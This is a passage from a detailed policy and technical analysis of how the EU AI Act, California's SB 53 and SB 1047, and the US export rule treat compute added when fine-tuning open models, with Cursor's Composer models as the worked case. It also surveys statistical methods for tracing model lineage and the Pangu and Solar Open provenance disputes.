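If neither the original model nor the modified one has systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only its own changes. It must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used, and publish a summary of that data. A new provider based outside the EU also needs an authorised representative there. A new provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and meets the Commission's other conditions needs only the copyright policy and the data summary.

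The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. Once the modifier becomes a provider, the modified model is presumed to have systemic risk too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties. The guidelines limit the required documentation to the modification, but they don't limit the systemic-risk duties in this way. Someone who supplied just over a quarter of the total compute could therefore have to assess dangers that come mostly from the original training.

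The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This suggests that the original provider should consider smaller modifications in its own assessment. A modifier that stays below a third may still have duties, because the AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning products built around a model.

### Fixed amounts in California

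SB 53 places its duties on "frontier developers". A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to meet the threshold of 1e26 operations. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9e25 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2e25. The result is a frontier model, with a total of 1.1e26 FLOP. But on this wording neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used enough compute itself.

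The law's phrase "the person has used" more naturally means the company's own 2e25. But a regulator could argue that anyone who builds on the original training run has used its compute, because the definition refers to the technical specifications of a frontier model, which include that run.

The wording could also let related companies avoid frontier developer status by splitting a project. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue in deciding whether a frontier developer is a large one, but its definitions have no such rule for compute. If one subsidiary trained the 9e25 base and its sister company added the 2e25, neither would clearly be a frontier developer, although their parent paid for all 1.1e26. A court might well disregard the split and treat the companies as one developer.

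California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had a separate test for fine-tuning. The bill covered models trained with more than 1e26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3e25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuning below either threshold would have produced a derivative, and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

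For a base model trained with just over 1e26 FLOP, SB 1047's limit of 3e25 FLOP would have been a little under a third of the original compute, nearly the same as the EU's limit. For a base model trained with 1e27 FLOP, it would have been only 3%. A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the original compute as base models grow.

### The derived-model test in the US export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US Department of Commerce rule, used added compute for a different purpose, export control. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 1e26 or more operations, but exempted weights that anyone could download. It therefore had to set how much further a company could train an open model and keep the result private before the exemption ended.

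The rule sets the limit at a fixed number of additional operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever is higher. The fixed number is 2e25 in the introduction but 2.5e25 in the regulatory text, so summaries can differ depending on which passage they are based on. The introduction's figure is probably a slip, because the regulatory text is the operative part and 2.5e25 is exactly a quarter of the 1e26 threshold.

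It is also unclear what the 25% is a percentage of. The text refers to the operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry has two notes with that number. One is a technical note that defines operations as pretraining plus all later training. The other concerns the compute needed to match the best open model. The technical note seems the better fit, because it is the one that contains a definition. On that reading, the limit is a quarter of the derived model's total:

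added > ¼ × (original + added), or added > ⅓ × original

This is the EU's test in another form. It also makes the 2.5e25 figure redundant, since a quarter of any total above 1e26 is more than 2.5e25. If the 25% were measured against the original model's compute alone, the limit would be lower.

The next table shows roughly how much compute a fine-tuner would have to add to an open base model to meet each test. The last column uses the reading based on the technical note.

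| Base model (FLOP) | EU | SB 53 | SB 1047 | Export rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9e24 | 2.0e24 | 1e26 | Base not covered | 9.4e25 |
| 9e25 | 3e25 | 1e26 | Base not covered | 3e25 |
| 2e26 | 6.7e25 | 1e26 | 3e25 | 6.7e25 |
| 1e27 | 3.3e26 | 1e26 | 3e25 | 3.3e26 |

The EU's test is the strictest for small base models and one of the most lenient for very large ones. Adding 2e25 FLOP to the 9e25 FLOP base model would not make a fine-tuner responsible for the model under any of the four tests.

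The export rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### How much compute did Cursor add?

Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are useful test cases because Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has partly disclosed how its own compute compares with that used to train the base model, Kimi K2.5.

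According to Digital Applied (2026), Robinson wrote in a post on X on 20 March 2026 that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, and Cursor's training for the rest. He didn't give a unit. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) also reports the quarter as a share of compute, but The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* describes it as a share of pretraining. The wording of the post supports eWeek's version. Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, described the continued pretraining and reinforcement learning as "a 4x scale-up". This would match Robinson's figure if Sanger was comparing the final total with the base, but he may have been comparing it with Cursor's previous model.

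Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that Composer 2.5 started from the same K2.5 checkpoint. Its text gives no compute shares, but it includes a chart of the model's training. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that attributes 85% of the compute to Cursor, 7.5% to Kimi K2 and 7.5% to Kimi K2.5.

The equal shares for K2 and K2.5 are good evidence that the chart measures FLOP, because by the rule of thumb, K2's pretraining and the further training that produced K2.5 each took about 3e24 FLOP. Cursor could have calculated those figures from Moonshot's published parameter and token counts, but it probably had no record of Moonshot's chip hours. The chart also shows that Cursor counted both stages as inherited. If Robinson did the same two months earlier, his quarter is the full 5.9e24 FLOP.

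| Model | Inherited (FLOP) | Added by Cursor (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.9e24 | 1.8e25 | 2.4e25 |
| Composer 2 if the quarter is K2.5's own stage only | 5.9e24 | 9e24 | 1.5e25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.9e24 | 3.3e25 | 3.9e25 |

If Cursor had used all 1.8e25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, at about 10 FLOP per active parameter for each token, it would have processed some 55 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as were used to pretrain K2 and K2.5. The real number is probably lower, because the continued pretraining used passages of up to 256,000 tokens, and the 10 FLOP figure leaves out the extra compute that long passages require. Cursor has not published token counts that would confirm this.

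### Do rollouts count?

In reinforcement learning, a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Composer 2 made several attempts at each task, and an attempt could include reading files, running commands and editing code. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes generating the rollouts on separate machines, with another company, Fireworks AI, running the model. Using another company's machines shouldn't matter for the EU's test, which concerns the compute used for the modification, regardless of who owns the chips.

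Generating the rollouts and running a reference model over them account for 4 of the roughly 10 FLOP per parameter per token. The EU's two definitions of training compute may treat those 4 FLOP differently. The broader definition applies to models with systemic risk and includes compute used to generate private synthetic data. The annex doesn't name rollouts, but they fit this description well.

For other models, including K2.5, compute counts only if it directly contributes to updating the parameters. The guidelines don't settle whether generating rollouts does. A developer could argue that it only prepares the data for an update, in which case 6 of the 10 FLOP would count. The Commission could answer that reinforcement learning can't update anything without rollouts.

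The American rules are somewhat clearer. SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the rollouts. The export rule counted the operations used to generate unpublished training data if one model produced the data for more than 10% of the training operations. It treated different checkpoints of a model as the same model, so rollouts in a long reinforcement learning run would normally meet those conditions. In some cases the export rule also counted the compute used to train the model that generated the data, which the EU leaves out, but it never counted the same operation twice.

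### Each test applied to Composer

A third of K2.5's training compute is 2.0e24 FLOP. By the best estimate, Cursor added about nine times that amount for Composer 2 and 17 times for Composer 2.5. Cursor is therefore the provider of both models under the EU's test, if they are general-purpose and on the EU market. A model that generates text or code and took more than 1e23 FLOP to train normally qualifies as general-purpose, unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks well. Cursor specialised Composer in programming, but K2.5 was a general model, and Composer probably did not lose most of its other abilities. Offering a model inside one's own product counts as placing it on the market.

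The result doesn't depend much on the uncertain details. If the quarter covered only K2.5's own stage, all of Cursor's compute went into reinforcement learning, and rollouts and the reference model were left out of the count, the 9e24 FLOP would fall to 5.4e24, still well above the limit of 2.0e24. Getting below the limit would also require assuming that Robinson was comparing chip time and that Cursor's chips were a third as efficient as Moonshot's, which would bring the figure to 1.8e24.

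Both models also exceed 1e25 FLOP in total by these estimates, although K2.5 alone does not. The guidelines' section on modifiers discusses only original models that already have systemic risk, but the ordinary rule on cumulative compute leads to the same result here. Cursor would have to notify the Commission and manage the risks of the whole model, including any that came from Moonshot's training on 30 trillion tokens, while Moonshot would have no such duties for K2.5. Cursor could try to show that Composer isn't among the most advanced models, but it called Composer 2 "a frontier-level coding model" in its own report, which would make this harder.

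Even under the lighter duties, Cursor would have to disclose more than it seems to have done. A provider has to publish a summary of the data it used for additional pretraining and fine-tuning, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists that data as undisclosed for Composer 2.5.

Neither model would meet the American tests. Both totals are below 1e26 FLOP, so neither is a frontier model in California, and the export rule would not have covered them. Cursor's 3.3e25 FLOP for Composer 2.5 exceeds SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, but that threshold applied only when the base was a covered model, and K2.5 was far too small to be one.

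Cursor's next model may avoid this problem because the company is training it from scratch with SpaceXAI. The model is larger and will use ten times more total compute. If Cursor means ten times Composer 2.5's total, that is about 3.9e26 FLOP. If the two companies split the work equally, each would use more than 1e26 FLOP, so California's definition would cover both.

Oddly, the EU's relative test can also exempt the company that adds more compute. Cursor becomes a provider by adding about 1.8e25 FLOP to K2.5, but the company that adds 2e25 FLOP to the 9e25 base does not, although it made a much larger model. The Commission would say that the second model changed less in proportion, and that the base model's developer already has to manage the base model's systemic risk. That is a fair answer if the developer can foresee what others will do with the base model.

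### A chain of smaller modifications

Several companies can modify a model in turn without any of them adding more than a third to its training compute. Suppose a base model took 6.0e24 FLOP to train, and three companies in turn each add 30% of the compute of the model they receive.

| Step | Added compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 6.0e24 |
| Company A | 1.8e24 | 7.8e24 |
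| Company B | 2.3e24 | 1.01e25 |
| Company C | 3.0e24 | 1.32e25 |

The total has more than doubled and passed 1e25, yet none of the three companies is a provider if "the original model" means the one each company started from. If it means the base model at the start of the chain, the limit is 2.0e24 for all three, and companies B and C exceed it. The guidelines don't specify which reading applies to a chain.

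Another option is to count all the compute added since the last model that had a provider. Company B would then be responsible, because it and company A together added 4.1e24. This would close the gap, but company B would have to find out how much company A had trained the model, and its status would depend partly on that training.

A single company could also train in two stages, adding 20% each time. The Commission treats a provider's successive versions as one model, which suggests adding the two stages together. But that rule covers work by or for the provider, and this company would become a provider only if the stages were added. A regulator would still have good reason to add them, because treating each stage separately would make the test easy to avoid.

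### Crossing 1e25 without a provider

A single modification can also take a model past 1e25 FLOP while adding less than a third of the original's training compute, if the original took between 7.5e24 and 1e25 FLOP. For example, a developer that adds 2e24 FLOP to its own 9e24 FLOP model has to notify the Commission. If another company adds the same 2e24 FLOP instead, it isn't a provider, because it has added only 22%. The original developer has nothing to report either, because its own model still has 9e24 FLOP.

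The Commission has some discretion, because the one-third test is only indicative. The deciding criterion is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that moving a model into the systemic-risk class is such a change. However, the 1e25 threshold is only a proxy for capability, and a model at 1.1e25 may be barely more capable than it was at 9e24.

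It would be simpler to make anyone who takes a model past 1e25 FLOP responsible for it, but a company that added 1e21 FLOP to a model trained with 9.9999e24 would then take on duties for the whole model because of a trivial amount of training. Requiring a minimum share of the compute, say 5%, would avoid the worst cases but add another arbitrary limit.

### Big changes from little compute

The most serious objection to any compute test is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. Parmar and colleagues raised their base model's average score by about seven points with less than 4% more compute. DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 0.2% of its GPU time. Training can also remove a model's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with weapons, and the Bureau of Industry and Security points out that this is easier for someone who has the weights.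 A company could remove those safeguards with far less than a third of the original compute, making the model more dangerous without improving its capabilities.

A large amount of compute doesn't guarantee a large change either. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming benchmark, against 36.0 for K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of programming problems, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's tests and 73.0 in Moonshot's. By Moonshot's figure, a modification that used about three times the base model's compute barely changed the score on the public benchmark.

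The Commission could in principle treat somebody as a provider after a small but dangerous modification, because the test is only indicative. Its web page makes this look unlikely, since it ties provider status to exceeding the one-third threshold. A compute threshold lets modifiers work out whether they would become providers before training starts, while a test based on capabilities or risk would require evaluating the model before and after. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a similar concern for small users, and said its limit was meant to let people fine-tune open models for beneficial purposes.

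*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines the alternatives. Governments could place duties directly on the companies that modify models, but these companies are numerous and varied, and the rules could discourage useful work. Governments could instead require the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make. Softer options include voluntary guidance and clarifying how liability law applies. Williams and colleagues expect that rules for original developers will be necessary, and think that direct rules may also be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

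Open weights fit that last case best, because the original developer has little technical control once somebody has downloaded them. The developer can still set licence conditions. Moonshot's licence for K2.5 requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, according to Digital Applied. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot also said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Such terms can apply however little compute the modifier adds, but the original developer chooses what they protect, and this clause protects credit for the model, not its safety.

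## How can an outsider tell where a model's weights came from?

Adding up lineage compute requires knowing the parent models, which developers don't always name. Cursor, for instance, confirmed that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 only after outsiders noticed. An outsider can read what the developer has disclosed, or test whether two models are related.

### What developers disclose

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its *Model Documentation Form* has a "model dependencies" entry, where developers who modified or fine-tuned general-purpose models already on the market must list those models' names and versions. Everyone else writes "N/A". The entry has room for several parent models, so it works for merged models. It doesn't cover parents that never reached the market, so a developer could build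 two products on the same unreleased checkpoint and write "N/A" for both.

Companies that build products on the model should receive their part of the documentation without asking, but the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities see theirs only after the AI Office requests it.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of parents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
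| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |

A company that builds on the model therefore learns the parents' names, but not enough to calculate the lineage compute or the limit under the one-third test. The public may learn nothing, since the code only recommends publication, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The form doesn't require proof of parentage either. It has an entry for evidence of authenticity, such as a file's hash, but a hash only identifies the released file and doesn't show which weights training started from.

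Google publishes a similar entry in its Gemini model cards. In the card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google says the model is not a modification or a fine-tune of an earlier one. Outsiders can't check this because Gemini's weights are secret. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, uploaders can name one or more base models and label the new model as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or compressed copy. The site uses this information to draw family trees, but it doesn't verify it, and uploaders can leave the field blank.

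### Comparing weights

Anyone can compare two models whose weights are public. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. This test suits lineage compute well, because a student model that learned only from a teacher's outputs counts as independent of the teacher.

The test works because the neurons in a feed-forward network have no natural order. Swapping two neurons together with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, and random initialisation is equally likely to produce either order. The test pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other. In unrelated models, the pairing is a random shuffle. If one model descends from the other, each neuron tends to pair with the one in the same position, because training changes neurons without reordering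 them. The test converts this agreement in position into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least as closely. An auditor who flags every p-value up to 0.01 will wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, whatever data the models were trained on.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter design, and the p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. One descendant of Llama 2, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself. This exceeds the EU's one-third limit, so the test can work even for modifications large enough to make somebody a provider.

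Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the neurons, so the researchers devised a second version. In many current models, each neuron has two sets of input weights, and a shuffle has to move both together. The second version matches neurons between the two models using each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B each layer of Meta's pruned Llama 3.2 3B came from. Its results aren't exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs of models.

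*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) introduces MDIR, a method that compares two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. MDIR calculates the rotation that best aligns the two models' embeddings. The null hypothesis is that this rotation is random, as it should be if the models are unrelated. The next table gives the paper's results for five methods, including MDIR, on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models.

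| Method | Accuracy | Related pairs found with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 100% | 100% |

LeaFBench has no pruned or enlarged models, so Zhang and Goldstein also tested 25 other models. MDIR correctly linked DeepSeek-V3.1 to V3, two upcycled Qwen models to their dense parents, and the pruned Llama 3.2 models to Llama 3.1. It can miss a relationship if the developer has recently replaced the embeddings. The researchers gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary with blank embeddings and continued training it. MDIR found no relationship after 1.6 billion tokens, but after 3.3 billion the p-value was about 10^−4750, apparently because the inherited layers had pushed the new embeddings into the old arrangement.

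How well other weight comparisons work depends on how the model was changed. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested small GPT-2 models with a score that is close to 1 for descendants. Fine-tuned and pruned descendants scored at least 0.855, while distilled students scored about 0.002. But *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that two older weight comparisons failed after aggressive pruning of whole units. Its own method, which compares attention patterns, still gave similarities of at least 0.988.

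### Comparing outputs

An outsider can usually only send prompts to a closed model and read its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether a model's outputs resemble those of its supposed parent more than unrelated models' outputs do. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. The other 5 to 10% were false positives, and that share would be higher in a population where derived models are rarer.

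*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs the parent model's next-token probabilities but only ordinary text from the suspect model. The test assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade detection.

A model's outputs are less reliable evidence of its ancestry than its weights, especially after a lot of further training. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the first Llama's did, even though Code Llama descends from Llama 2 and the first Llama was trained independently. Unrelated models can also give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts, and a model distilled from another may resemble it without inheriting any of its weights.

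Unusual knowledge can be better evidence, because two developers are unlikely to have taught their models the same obscure skill by coincidence. Zhang and Goldstein describe a case in which people compared how the models Llama3-V and MiniCPM read rare oracle-bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing.

### Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI published a paper claiming that Huawei had upcycled it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the weights vary in each of a layer's four attention matrices. This gives four curves per model, each running from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927.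 Most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that critics had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in the released code. Huawei said it had used other developers' open-source code in line with the usual standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Such reuse could explain the notice even if no weights were copied.

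The statistical evidence is worth taking seriously. The method, listed as PDF in the table of test results, found 99.2% of related pairs with 1% false alarms. Yoon and colleagues also found strong similarities between Qwen1.5-MoE and the dense model that Alibaba had openly upcycled to make it.

But the evidence is not proof. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers often have similar values, so two curves can match by chance more easily than the number of points suggests. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which the paper attributes to shared methods and infrastructure, so similar training might produce a high correlation without copied weights. The main comparison covered 12 models, or 66 pairs, too few to show how rarely unrelated models reach 0.927.

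The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis has since disappeared from GitHub. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models of "unclear origin". Both models' weights are public, so an outsider could run a neuron-matching test, which would be stronger evidence than the correlation or the denial.

If Pangu was built from Qwen2.5-14B, as alleged, its lineage compute would roughly double. Huawei reports training on 13 trillion tokens, and the model has about 16 billion active parameters, which gives 1.2e24 FLOP. Qwen2.5-14B took about 1.6e24 FLOP, so the total would be 2.8e24. Huawei would be the provider under the EU's test either way, because its own compute is far more than a third of Qwen's.

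### Solar Open

Upstage, a South Korean company, built Solar Open 100B for a government programme that required models trained from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of rival company Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had fine-tuned the model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he pointed to a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale the signals passing through each layer.

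The measure was cosine similarity, which shows how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so their lists point in nearly the same direction across models. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although one rises and the other falls. Correlation subtracts each list's average first, and for these two lists it is −1.

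Ko's company, Sionic AI, later withdrew the original argument in a new analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The new analysis added two comparisons that the accusation had lacked, one with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and one with Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
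| INTELLECT-3 and GLM (related) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and GLM (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi's normalisation weights have a higher cosine similarity to GLM's than Solar Open's do, and Solar Open's correlation with GLM is similar to that of any unrelated model. This makes it very unlikely that Solar Open is a light fine-tune of GLM, but Sionic AI cautions that normalisation weights alone can't settle the question. The ones it compared make up less than 0.0002% of the model.

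Upstage answered the original accusation within a day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints at a briefing attended by about 70 people from industry and government, according to Digital Today. He also said that only 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary overlapped with the other model's, while related vocabularies usually share more than 70%. KoreaTechDesk reports that the training loss started high and fell gradually. Training from random weights should produce this pattern. An untrained model guesses almost evenly among all tokens, so with a vocabulary of 196,000, its loss should start near ln(196,000), or about 12.2. A copied model with a new vocabulary could also start with a high loss, but that loss would probably fall much faster.

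Kim said that the disputed weights made up 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different. This argument from Upstage was as weak as the accusation, because a comparison of normalisation weights can't show anything about the rest of the model.

Ko had deleted his report by 3 January, when he apologised for going public before checking further. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that he claimed in a later post that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code. Upstage replied that it could not have copied the code because large developers don't publish their training code. Shared code would not add to Solar Open's lineage compute in any case.

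The available evidence supports Upstage's account much more strongly than the accusation. The records came from Upstage itself, but a full set of checkpoints would be hard to fake, because outsiders could test whether each one led to the next.

### What proof of descent leaves open

A positive test shows that two models are related, but not which one came first. Suppose model Y took 3e24 FLOP to train, and a test links model X to it. If X started from the finished Y, it inherited 3e24 FLOP. If both started from a common ancestor that took 1e24, X inherited only 1e24. Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet tell these cases apart. It also counts two models as related if they only started from the same random weights, in which case X inherited no compute.

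Even when the parent is certain, its compute may not be. If the estimate P could be wrong by a factor of k in either direction and the child's developer added A, the child's total lies between

A + P/k and A + k × P

The next table uses a parent whose training compute is estimated at 3e24 FLOP, with k = 3. The last column also allows the unknown branch point to fall anywhere in the second half of the parent's run.

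| Added compute (FLOP) | Child's total if it inherited the full run | Child's total if the branch point is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 1.1e24 to 9.1e24 | 6e23 to 9.1e24 |
| 3e24 | 4.0e24 to 1.2e25 | 3.5e24 to 1.2e25 |
| 3e25 | 3.1e25 to 3.9e25 | 3.05e25 to 3.9e25 |

The compute estimate for a lightly trained child is almost as uncertain as its parent's, and its highest value is about eight times its lowest. Not knowing the branch point raises this to 15 times. Neither uncertainty matters much for the child with 3e25 FLOP of added compute. The child with the middle amount of added compute could be above or below the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, and no further test of its ancestry would settle which.

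It may also be unclear whether a model reused any of its named predecessor's weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Upstage's next model as "scaled up from Solar Open 1", which could refer to the weights or only to the design. Based on the active parameters and token counts that Upstage publishes, training took about 1.4e24 FLOP for the first model and 1.1e24 for the second. The second model's lineage compute is therefore about 2.5e24 FLOP if it started from the first one's final weights, and 1.1e24 if it started from random ones.

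The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* page names Mistral 7B as the base of Upstage's older SOLAR 10.7B, and MDIR correctly identified which of Mistral's layers Upstage had stacked. Each trillion tokens of Mistral's training took about 4e22 FLOP by the rule of thumb. But the same page notes that Mistral has disclosed nothing about its training data, so we can only guess the number of tokens and the inherited compute.
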